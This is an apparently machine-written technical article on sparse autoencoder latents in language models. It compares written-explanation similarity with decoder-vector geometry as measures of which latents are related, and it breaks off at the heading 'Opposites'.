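# Explanation text and activation geometry as measures of which model features are related

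## Sparse autoencoder latents and their written explanations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, use SAEs to break that state into units, called latents, that they can examine one at a time. A dictionary can hold millions of latents, too many for people to read through, so a second language model usually writes a short description of each. People may then call latents neighbours, families or duplicates based on the wording of the descriptions, the geometry of the vectors, how often the latents are active together, or their effects on the model's output. Pairs that are related by one of these measures may not be related by another.

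### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation for every token. The activation is a vector a(x) of n numbers, where x is the token and the text before it. Many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this total as the embedding of the input plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

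Many of a network's neurons, the single coordinates of its hidden layers, are hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. This is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties of text than it has dimensions, so the directions for those properties must overlap and each neuron contributes to several of them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that neurons can appear polysemantic even without overlap, if the directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes.

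Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) made the best-known comparison of latents with neurons in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then had another model explain 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict from each explanation when the unit would be active. The predictions were clearly better for the latents. Most of the latents also didn't correspond to single neurons. For 82% of those sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

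### The equations

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation a(x) into m numbers h_1(x), …, h_m(x), all of them zero or greater, with m usually several times n or more. The decoder holds m vectors d_1, …, d_m in the same space as the activation, together with a constant vector b, and it rebuilds the activation as

â(x) = h_1(x) d_1 + h_2(x) d_2 + … + h_m(x) d_m + b = Σ_j h_j(x) d_j + b.

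In the standard design the encoder computes

h_j(x) = max(0, u_j · a(x) + c_j),

where u_j is a learned encoder vector and c_j a learned offset. Latent j therefore stays at zero unless the activation reaches far enough along u_j. When h_j(x) is above zero, the latent fires. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the average of

‖a(x) − â(x)‖² + λ Σ_j h_j(x)

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises firing, and it is what keeps most latents silent on most tokens. The decoder vectors typically have length one, because otherwise the network could escape the penalty by shrinking every h_j and stretching every d_j to match. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest values.

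Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore lie outside the dictionary, and comparing latents cannot capture it.

A latent consists of an activation function h_j and a decoder vector d_j. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and reserves the word "feature" for a property of the model that a latent may or may not capture. Many papers use "feature" for both the latent and the property. A concept is a category that a person can name, such as bridges or legal citations. Whether a given latent matches a concept is always an open question, and Barez and colleagues allow that a network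 may rely on units of information that people have no word for.

### When a latent fires and what it adds

The encoder vector u_j determines when the latent fires, so it has to separate the right inputs from all others. The decoder vector d_j is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, so it has to help rebuild the activation. The equations don't require the two vectors to be equal. An early SAE paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), found that in one type of layer more latents stayed in use when the encoder and decoder had separate matrices. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine of the angle between each latent's two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) in two public collections of SAEs. The mean was about 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B, though it fell to roughly 0.55 in early layers,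 and was well below 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A latent's effect on the output also depends on later layers, which transform what it adds to the activation. Researchers study this effect by intervening on the latent. In ablation, they set h_j(x) to zero, which removes h_j(x) d_j from the activation, and run the rest of the model to see what changes. In steering, they add or strengthen d_j to change the model's behavior. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

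Another latent from the same work shows why intervention is needed. It fired on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid arguments, but not on a typo in English prose. Only steering showed that it also had a matching effect on the model's output. Turning the latent up made the model produce an error message for code that had no bug, and pushing it far below zero made the model predict the output that buggy code would have given if it had been correct.

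In that case, the tokens that activate the latent match its effect on the output, but often the two differ. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. They projected each decoder vector onto the vocabulary to list the 20 tokens it most directly favours. They then measured how many of the tokens that activated the latent were on the list, and how much more likely a listed token became in the output when the latent was amplified. Latents in the first half of the network tended to score well on the input measure and close to zero on the output measure, and in the last third the pattern reversed.

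One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has "primary" on its 20-token list, but strong steering with it only made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a sentence from the word "primary". A latent in layer 22 has "hair" on its list but fires on none of the listed tokens. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Middle-layer latents scored low on both checks. This may be due as much to the limits of a 20-token list as to the latents themselves, because the checks would miss any effect that a short list of words can't express.

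In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 215 latents with well-tested descriptions of both the input that activates them and the output they promote. They judged that the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents, though this figure depends on where one draws the line between the same meaning and a neighbouring one. Most of the differing descriptions were still clearly linked. For example, one latent responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The evidence established no link for about 7% of the 215, including a latent that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

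### Splitting and absorption

The latents in a dictionary also depend on its size and on the penalty for firing. Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found a single "San Francisco" latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The training objective alone can cause splitting, so such a family may not reflect finer detail in the model itself. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Makelov and colleagues, who built artificial data from just two sources and found that a dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two.

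Absorption occurs when a specific latent takes over part of what a general latent represents, so the general latent fails to fire where it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that does not fire on the word "short", where a latent for "short" fires instead.

The penalty on firing causes absorption. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. On the word "short" the activation is s + t. A dictionary with one latent for each direction fires both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. A dictionary whose "short" latent has the decoder vector (s + t)/√2 can rebuild the same activation by firing that latent alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Since "short" always starts with S, the merged vector never causes an error. Shi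 and colleagues note that a construction like this does not prove that the best possible dictionary must absorb, but it does show how absorption can lower the training loss.

Chanin and colleagues used ablation to trace the effect in a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The "starts with S" latent was a fairly good detector, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81. On the word "short", however, spelling depended on the latent for "short", and ablating that latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent's decoder vector, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The two latents therefore share a direction and a role in spelling, even though they do not fire together on this word.

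### Written explanations

An explanation, or label, is a short description of a latent in ordinary language. Usually, a language model called the explainer receives the passages on which the latent fired most strongly and writes a phrase that covers them. The explanation therefore summarizes only the latent's strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues found that their latents became less specific at lower strengths. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The procedure also leaves out the latent's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared explanations based on activating text with explanations based on effects on the output. Each type did better on the test that matched the kind of evidence it was based on, often by wide margins.

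### What "related" can mean

There are four common measures of how closely two latents are related:

- Explanation similarity is the cosine between text embeddings of the two explanations, that is, between vectors that a separate model assigns to pieces of text according to their meaning.
- Decoder cosine is the cosine of the angle between the two decoder vectors.
- Co-activation is the degree to which the two latents fire on the same inputs, over a stated set of texts.
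- Causal similarity is the degree to which removing one latent changes the model's output in the same way as removing the other.

Decoder cosine and co-activation make up activation geometry because both come from the model's activations, without any text description or intervention. Suvorikova and colleagues list all four notions of relatedness and note that they can conflict.

Under each measure, a latent's neighbourhood is the k latents ranked closest to it, even if none of them is close. Templeton and colleagues mapped neighbourhoods using the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. They found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge latent, latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out, and latents for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, further still. They concluded that the distance between decoder vectors roughly corresponds to how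 related the concepts are.

That conclusion already combines two measures. The angles selected the neighbours, but seeing that Alcatraz belongs near the bridge required a description in words of what each latent responds to. The map does not show whether the Alcatraz and bridge latents fire on the same passages, or whether removing each one would change the model's answers in the same way. Someone who calls two latents related could be claiming any of these things.

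## Relatedness by the text of explanations

Explanation similarity compares two latents by comparing their English explanations. Once the explanations exist, the measure makes no further use of the language model under study. Suvorikova and colleagues do not study this measure, so their formal results about the numerical measures do not apply to it.

### From activating passages to a map

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, an interactive tool that applies the whole procedure to one dictionary. The dictionary is for SmolLM2, a small open language model, and has 36,864 latents, 64 for each of the 576 numbers in the activation.

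The first step is to collect text on which the latents fire. Marcílio-Jr and Eler processed 1.7 million sentences and kept the 16 contexts that most strongly activated each latent in layer 27. The choice of text affects which latents can be explained. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, and on average 15% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 never fired. Such latents get no explanation and can't appear in another latent's neighbourhood. The choice of contexts affects how well an explanation fits. Explanations written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations, while explanations written from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful.

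The 16 contexts then went to the explainer, GPT5-mini, with the activating token in double angle brackets. The prompt specified a description that was "concise but not too vague" and began with the words "This neuron captures...".

Marcílio-Jr and Eler then embedded the explanations with a text-embedding model, nomic-embed-text-v1.5. Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Nomic Embed*, describe how they trained the first version of this embedder. They gathered 470 million pairs of texts that belong together, such as the title and body of an article, and kept about 235 million after filtering. For a text q_i with partner d_i, training lowers the average of

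−log [ exp(s(q_i, d_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(q_i, d_j)/τ) ],

where s is the cosine, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all the partners in the same batch. The loss is small when a text has a much higher cosine with its own partner than with anyone else's. A further round of training used 1.6 million examples, many of them questions with their answers. "Similar" therefore means similar in the way that these pairs were.

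The cosines between these embeddings then rank each latent's neighbours. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) follows the same steps with sentence-BERT, whose embeddings have 384 dimensions, and uses the pairwise cosines directly. But 36,864 latents make about 680 million pairs, so an overview requires a picture.

Concept Explorer draws the explanation embeddings with a projection method called HUMAP. The method links each explanation to its nearest neighbours, with a weight p_ij that is larger for closer pairs. It then takes random walks along the links, stepping from i to j with probability p_ij / Σ_m p_im, and the explanations visited most often become landmarks. The landmarks form a coarser level, in which two landmarks count as similar if their surroundings overlap, and the process can repeat. Each level has its own two-dimensional picture. A user can select a landmark and redraw everything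 in its region of influence one level down. Flattening vectors of several hundred dimensions onto a plane always distorts some distances, so two points that touch on the screen may not be close in the embedding.

### A map of descriptions

Marcílio-Jr and Eler's tool stores only four things for each latent: the explanation, its embedding, the top contexts for the user to read, and an identification number. The layout depends only on the explanation embeddings, not on decoder vectors or on which latents fire together. Marcílio-Jr and Eler write that HUMAP serves to "visualize the activation latent structure" of the dictionary, but activations influence the map only through the explanations that GPT5-mini wrote about them.

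Isolated points and small regions of influence on the map directly show that a description is unusual, though the tool presents them as signs of a rare concept. A latent that almost never fires can appear in a dense cluster if its explanation mentions the end of a sentence, and a very active one can appear alone because the explainer chose odd words.

The map makes browsing much easier. In one region, the two authors found a family of latents for punctuation, including a few that specialise in dashes and list markers. In another, a single landmark represented 20 latents, and redrawing its region separated three groups: code tokens and glyphs, placeholder markers, and list separators. Someone clicking through 36,864 latents one at a time would be unlikely to put these groups together.

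The paper's "Markers" group calls for caution, though. Most of its 21 explanations refer to double angle brackets. According to one, latent 20480 fires for the bracketed token, whatever that token is. But the pipeline puts brackets around every activating token, so this description would fit any latent in the dictionary. The explainer's mistake produced shared wording that makes the latents look related.

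### The case for comparing text

Explanations are cheap to produce and compare. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million latents at $200, with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the SmolLM2 dictionary, estimated in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with its own pipeline and about $200,000 with earlier methods. Embedding the explanations adds little to the cost, because the Nomic embedder has only 137 million parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, already has explanations for many public dictionaries, and comparing them doesn't require running the original model.

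Explanations, unlike decoder vectors, can also be searched in English. A user can embed a phrase such as "legal citations" and retrieve the latents whose explanations have the closest embeddings. EleutherAI also suggested finding latents with similar explanations and testing whether each explanation is precise enough to tell them apart. Its example is a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation of this latent is too broad if it mentions only "stop" and too narrow if it mentions only "don't".

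Perhaps the strongest argument for using text is that it lets us compare latents whose vectors cannot be compared directly. The decoder vectors in Concept Explorer have 576 numbers, so we cannot compute their cosine with vectors from a model of a different width. Even when the widths match, the coordinates of two separately trained models do not correspond. Explanations of latents from different layers or models can still be embedded in the same space. *Position* (2025), which argues that separately trained SAEs should find consistent features, compared explanations without an embedder by giving GPT-4.1 the explanations of two matched latents and asking for a similarity score from 1 to 10.

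People can also check why two latents were matched by reading their explanations. If the latents are neighbours because both explanations mention menus, a reader can see that and decide whether it matters, whereas a decoder cosine of 0.6 doesn't show why two latents are close.

### Templates and length

Unrelated explanations can have a cosine well above zero, depending on the embedder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of Reddit comments had a mean cosine of 0.111 with mpnet and 0.520 with BGE, both widely used embedders. A cosine of 0.5 would be well above the average for random comments with mpnet but slightly below it with BGE.

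A shared template can raise the baseline further. Every explanation in Concept Explorer was meant to begin with "This neuron captures...", and Marcílio-Jr and Eler do not mention removing the phrase before embedding. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) asks its explainer for sentences of the form "This document contains X". A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose that each embedding e_i has length one and consists of a part along a shared direction t and a part of its own:

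e_i = α_i t + β_i r_i, with α_i² + β_i² = 1,

where r_i has length one and is at right angles to t. Then

cos(e_i, e_j) = α_i α_j + β_i β_j (r_i · r_j).

If the template takes up the same share of every explanation, all the cosines rise and the gaps between them shrink, but the ranking of neighbours stays the same. The ranking can change when the shares differ. For example, two short explanations with α = 0.8 that share only the template have a cosine of 0.64. A longer explanation with α = 0.4 may be about much the same thing as the first, with r_i · r_j = 0.5, but its cosine with the first would be only 0.60, so the unrelated latent would be the nearer neighbour.

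Liu and Shu found a similar effect of length in real embeddings, which are not such simple sums. They cut each of 20,000 comments off after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With BGE, the mean cosine rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, because longer texts lie closer to a direction that all the embeddings share. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no trend. The explanations in Concept Explorer range from about 15 to about 60 words, so length could affect which latents become neighbours. The size of any such effect is unknown, because Liu and Shu did not test the Nomic embedder and measured averages over groups of texts, not rankings.

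*When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026), a study of questionnaire items, checked in two ways whether shared wording was inflating similarities. It recomputed them after deleting every word that occurred in at least half of the items, and it replaced each item's embedding with the average embedding of 30 paraphrases written without the template phrases. Both checks would also work on explanations. If a feature's neighbour disappears once "This neuron captures" is removed, the two were matched because of the template. Subtracting the average embedding from every embedding is simpler but riskier. When Liu and Shu tried it with DeBERTa, an encoder not trained for sentence similarity, very short and very long texts came out more alike than texts of medium length.

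### Level of detail

General words make explanations similar even when the latents have little to do with each other. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two latents in Llama-3.1-8B with very different decoder vectors. Neuronpedia's explanations for them are "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The replacement explanations from the paper's own explainer are about HTML and CSS elements for the first latent and code that fills and migrates databases for the second.

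He and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's explanations with their own on 2,000 latents, using the embedder Qwen3-Embedding-4B for both. Among latents with distant decoder vectors, the average explanation similarity was 0.475 with the Neuronpedia text and 0.383 with theirs. The rate of "semantic collisions", where such latents get very similar explanations, fell from 15.92% to 3.74%. Because the embedder was the same, the difference came from the wording. But their explainer receives the decoder vector as input, so its explanations may differ for distant vectors partly because it had access to the distance. An explainer that reads only passages might gain less.

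An embedder's task setting also affects which texts it places close together. Nussbaum and colleagues give the example of "What is the capital of France?" In a similarity task, the nearest text should be a rewording of the question, but in a search engine it should be the statement that Paris is the capital. They therefore trained the embedder with prefixes that name the task, including one for clustering, one for classification and two for search. Marcílio-Jr and Eler do not say which prefix they used. The clustering prefix would suit a map, and a search prefix could give the same explanations different neighbours. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) states more generally that what a model learns to treat as similar depends entirely on its training.

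### Negation and opposites

Text embedders are often poor at separating a statement from its denial. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and a simple negation. Eight of nine embedders placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth had a tie. With gte-base, for example, the cosine with the original was 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. Across a larger set of sentences, a negated sentence was about as close to the original as a sentence that human raters had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to the way embedders learn words from the contexts they appear in, which makes them insensitive to opposites as well as to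 "not".

In a long text, a negation can have almost no effect on cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words and have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98.

Some of this apparent blindness comes from shared wording. People usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two, while a paraphrase replaces most of the words, so an embedder that responds to wording will tend to place the negation closer to the original. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the effect of wording from that of meaning. He built pairs of instructions with the same or reversed meaning and close or distant wording, then compared same-meaning and reversed pairs with similar overlap in wording. The score was the probability that a same-meaning pair had a higher cosine similarity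 than a reversed pair, so 0.5 is chance.

The best embedders scored about 0.81. Nomic-embed-text-v1.5, which Concept Explorer uses, scored 0.490 and 0.550 on the two tasks with full-size vectors, and 0.535 and 0.440 with shortened ones. It gave a cosine similarity of 0.9608 to two instructions that differed only in whether to withhold or administer a study drug. The test had only 80 pairs, all built from short instructions and labelled by one annotator, so it is better evidence that the choice of embedder matters than of how often comparisons of explanations would go wrong.

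Some explanations say what a latent does not respond to. The explanation for latent 598 in Concept Explorer describes decorative symbols "rather than substantive words", and the phrase "substantive words" may make its embedding more similar to those of latents that do respond to words. Other small edits cause similar problems. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists swapping subjects and objects, and attaching adjectives to the wrong noun. As its title indicates, training an embedder to notice such edits makes it generalize less well in retrieval. Cao's method leaves the embedder unchanged and gives more weight to the dimensions that are sensitive to negation, but only for tasks that need it.

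How much this matters depends on how the neighbourhood is used. Placing latents for opening and closing brackets side by side may help someone browsing a map, but it is a problem for someone removing duplicates, which Marcílio-Jr and Eler also suggest as a use for explanation similarity. Frias tested a widely used redundancy filter that discards a text if its cosine similarity with another is above 0.95. The filter dropped texts that disagreed with the other text in 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the embedder.

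### Form and topic

An explanation can describe what a token looks like, where it appears or what the surrounding text is about. Concept Explorer's explanations often do all three in one sentence. Latent 5954 captures "small UI/formatting glyphs and decorative non-word icons", typically before headings, menu items or navigation controls. Latents 16455, 3083, 5905 and 5094 have nearly the same description, with slightly different lists of arrows, bullets, boxes and chevrons. Any embedder would almost certainly place these explanations close together. It is impossible to tell from the text alone whether SmolLM2 has five versions of one latent or five latents for five symbols that GPT5-mini described in the same terms.

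Similar words for form can also group latents with different topics. Latent 11714 is in the same category, "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". Its explanation begins with "short, standalone identifier-like tokens" and gives file extensions as examples, but also "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Latent 18302 covers image placeholders and the "stop" in "Showstopper". The words "short", "token" and "label" make both explanations resemble those of the menu symbols.

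Topic can also affect which explanations are neighbours. The explanation for latent 26417 is about the boundaries of lists, "especially when starting lists of risk factors, symptoms, or steps" in medical texts, so it could be a neighbour of other list markers or of latents for symptoms. The embedder compresses form, position and topic into one vector, so the reader has to go back to the explanations to see which of these they share. Frias found that even within his groups of similar overlap, the cosine tended to rise with the number of shared words, which suggests that repeated terms such as "glyph" and "marker" would raise it considerably.

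*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-prose explanations with descriptions in a structured language. These descriptions matched ordinary explanations in accuracy and were more concise and consistent. With them, one could compare form and topic separately instead of using a single cosine similarity for both.

### What the explainer did not write down

Better embedders would reduce many of these distortions, but they can't recover information missing from the explanation. The explainer's prompt limits what the explanation can include. GPT5-mini's prompt, for example, contained no direct evidence of a latent's effect on SmolLM2's output. But the prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also lists the output tokens that a latent promotes or suppresses, and the explainer can mention them if they form a clear pattern.

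Telling the explainer which tokens a latent promotes can change the explanation a lot. EleutherAI describes a latent that fires on unrelated function words and punctuation marks. The explainer found no pattern in those passages, but when its prompt also listed "her", "she" and "herself" as tokens the latent promotes, it revised the explanation to mention female pronouns. The latent's text neighbours would therefore depend on the prompt, even though the latent is the same. Paulo and colleagues found a similar latent in Gemma 2 9B. It makes the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

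Explanations also tend to omit how a latent's activation is computed. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, point out that two latents may both have explanations about beauty even though one fires on the word itself and the other on a description of a beautiful scene. To measure this difference, they calculated how strongly a latent's activation responds to a small change in each token up to the point where it fires. They converted these responses into shares p_t that add up to one and took their entropy, −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t. A latent influenced equally by 2^H tokens would have an entropy of H bits.

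They then looked up nearest neighbours by explanation text in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. One latent has the explanation "references to individuals named Robert" and an entropy of about 1 bit, equivalent to two tokens. Its closest neighbour is another latent for the name Robert, also at 1 bit. The next two have entropies of 4.76 and 3.62 bits, equivalent to about 27 and 12 tokens. Both have the same explanation, "references to specific individuals or names", so their explanations have a similarity of exactly 1 with any embedder.

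## Relatedness by the direction of decoder vectors

Decoder cosine compares two latents using only the SAE's weights, so the explainer's choice of words can't affect it. For latents i and j, it is

cos(d_i, d_j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖),

or simply d_i · d_j when the decoder vectors have length one. A high value means that the latents add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction when they fire. It gives no information about when they fire, or whether they ever do so together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) preferred decoder cosine to a comparison of activations because it is cheaper to compute and captures a latent's effect on the reconstruction.

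### Chance level

A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02.

A latent's nearest neighbour is the closest of many candidates, so its cosine will be higher than that of a typical pair. In a dictionary of N = 65,000 random vectors, the cosines are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/48. A normal variable lands at least 4.2 standard deviations above its mean about once in 65,000 draws, so each vector's nearest neighbour should have a cosine of about 4.2/48, or 0.09, even though the vectors are random. The usual approximation, √(2 ln N / n), is slightly too high at 0.10. The closest of the dictionary's 2.1 billion pairs would reach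 only about 0.13.

These values depend on the width of the model. SmolLM2 has only 576 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.042, and the nearest of 36,864 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.17.

Real decoder vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the variances of the decoder vectors along their principal axes follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers. When a few axes hold much of the variance, unrelated vectors overlap more. If the variances are λ_1, …, λ_n and the vectors are centred on zero, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

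√(Σ_i λ_i²) / Σ_i λ_i,

which equals 1/√n only when all the variances are equal. In one dictionary for a layer of about 2,000 neurons, the cosines between frequently firing latents had a variance of 0.002. This is four times the value for random directions, and about what random vectors would give in 500 dimensions. Randomly chosen pairs from the same dictionary are therefore a better baseline than random vectors.

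### Splitting and duplicates

Splitting raises decoder cosine because the narrower latents keep a common part. Suppose that each of them combines a shared direction p with a direction s_i of its own, all at right angles:

d_i = α p + √(1 − α²) s_i.

Any two of these latents have a cosine of α². Absorption has a similar effect. The "short" latent in the earlier example has the decoder vector (s + t)/√2, so its cosine is 0.71 with the "starts with S" latent and 0.5 with a latent that absorbs the same direction for another S-word.

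A larger dictionary also contains new latents. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* suggests that these mostly reduce the reconstruction error, while finer versions of existing latents mostly reduce the sparsity penalty. Decoder cosine similarity helps distinguish the two kinds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. Many latents in the larger dictionary had a close counterpart in the smaller one, but 657 did not.

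Neighbourhoods of a fixed size are hard to compare across dictionaries of different sizes. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has eleven "San Francisco" latents. For any one of them, the other ten could fill a list of ten neighbours and push out the landmarks and nearby cities that would appear in the list from a smaller dictionary.

Some latents are nearly duplicates, and the standard training loss does nothing to prevent this. If two latents have the same decoder vector and fire at strengths h_1 and h_2 that add up to h, the reconstruction and the penalty are the same as for a single latent at strength h. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* counted pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. In standard dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, it found roughly 1.3 million such pairs for a very small model trained on children's stories, 196,000 for GPT-2 and 40,000 for OPT-125M.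 Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical, since only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

### Several latents on one curve

Latents can also have high cosines because together they cover a structure that no single direction can represent. Language models arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and the months likewise. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows why an SAE tends to divide such a structure among many latents.

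Suppose that a feature occupies d dimensions and has strength t, and that at most k latents may fire for it, with k less than d. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that reconstructing it to within an error ε takes at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

decoder vectors, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle covered by one latent at a time, the number grows in proportion to t/ε. An SAE whose latents can't be negative would need 32 evenly spaced directions to keep the error below 10%. Neighbouring directions would be 11.25° apart, with a cosine of 0.98. If k is at least d, a set of d vectors is enough, provided that their coefficients can take either sign.

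The sparsity penalty favours extra latents even when a few would suffice. As with absorption, using one latent that points between two perpendicular decoder vectors incurs a smaller penalty than firing both. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding these intermediate directions lowers the best achievable loss. Their proof applies to a penalty on the sum of activations, but not to designs that keep only the k largest activations.

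They also trained one of those designs, TopK, on artificial activations built from features of known dimension. When they cut the number of latents allowed to fire from 64 to 32, the number accounting for most of the representation of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647. The share of the feature's variance that the SAE explained fell from 93% to 47%. Four-dimensional features still used about eight latents. The size of a family can therefore depend on how many latents are allowed to fire as well as on the feature.

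Dalili and Mahdavi looked for such families in real dictionaries by clustering the decoder vectors of published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. For Mistral-7B, they linked vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into tightly linked groups. For each cluster of more than three latents, they counted the principal components needed to capture 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio of latents to components was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B.

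These ratios suggest that some clusters hold more latents than they have dimensions, but they overstate the effect. The count includes only the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance, so even a cluster of mutually perpendicular vectors would have a ratio between about 1.25 and 1.5. The Mistral-7B ratio is only a little above that range. The two models' ratios are also hard to compare because the clustering methods differed.

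Clusters with a clear shape may be rare. The researchers who first found the circles of days and months in these two models also grouped latents by decoder cosine similarity. They looked through about 2,000 Mistral-7B clusters, and only the days and months seemed clearly interesting. They might have missed shapes that don't show up in a two-dimensional plot.

### Ends of the same curve

Decoder cosine can be high between neighbouring points on a curve but low between distant ones. If seven latents, one for each day of the week, had decoder vectors with half their squared length in a shared "day" direction and half in a plane where the days are evenly spaced around a circle, adjacent days would have a cosine of 0.81, days two steps apart 0.39, and days three steps apart 0.05. A list of Monday's nearest neighbours would include Tuesday and Sunday, but Thursday might rank no higher than unrelated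 latents. Linking vectors in a chain, as Dalili and Mahdavi did for Mistral-7B, would recover the whole week.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes three ways in which latents can cover a manifold (a curved line or surface). In "shattering", each point has its own latent. In "compact capture", a few latents act as coordinates for the whole manifold. "Dilution" lies between the two, with a moderate number of partly overlapping latents that each cover a region. Goodfire produced all three with artificial data, but found dilution in real models. In a manifold for temperature, for example, one latent fires at the cold end and another at the hot end. Goodfire finds manifolds by grouping latents according to their firing patterns instead of their decoder vectors.

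We can also look for latents that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, even if they are at right angles within it. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with 16,384 decoder vectors for Gemma-2-9B. He used decoder vectors because they show which latents write into similar parts of the residual stream. He was looking for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, in which a point's position could represent a mixture of several states. He selected 13 clusters of 4 to 26 latents for closer study.

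A cluster can have the right shape without representing a mixture, because its latents may cover different regions of the same space. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the cluster did. Five of the 13 clusters passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three randomly assembled groups passed, although all three met the same geometric criteria. Closeness or a shared subspace is therefore a reason to examine a group of latents, but it doesn't establish that they represent one variable.

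### Opposites

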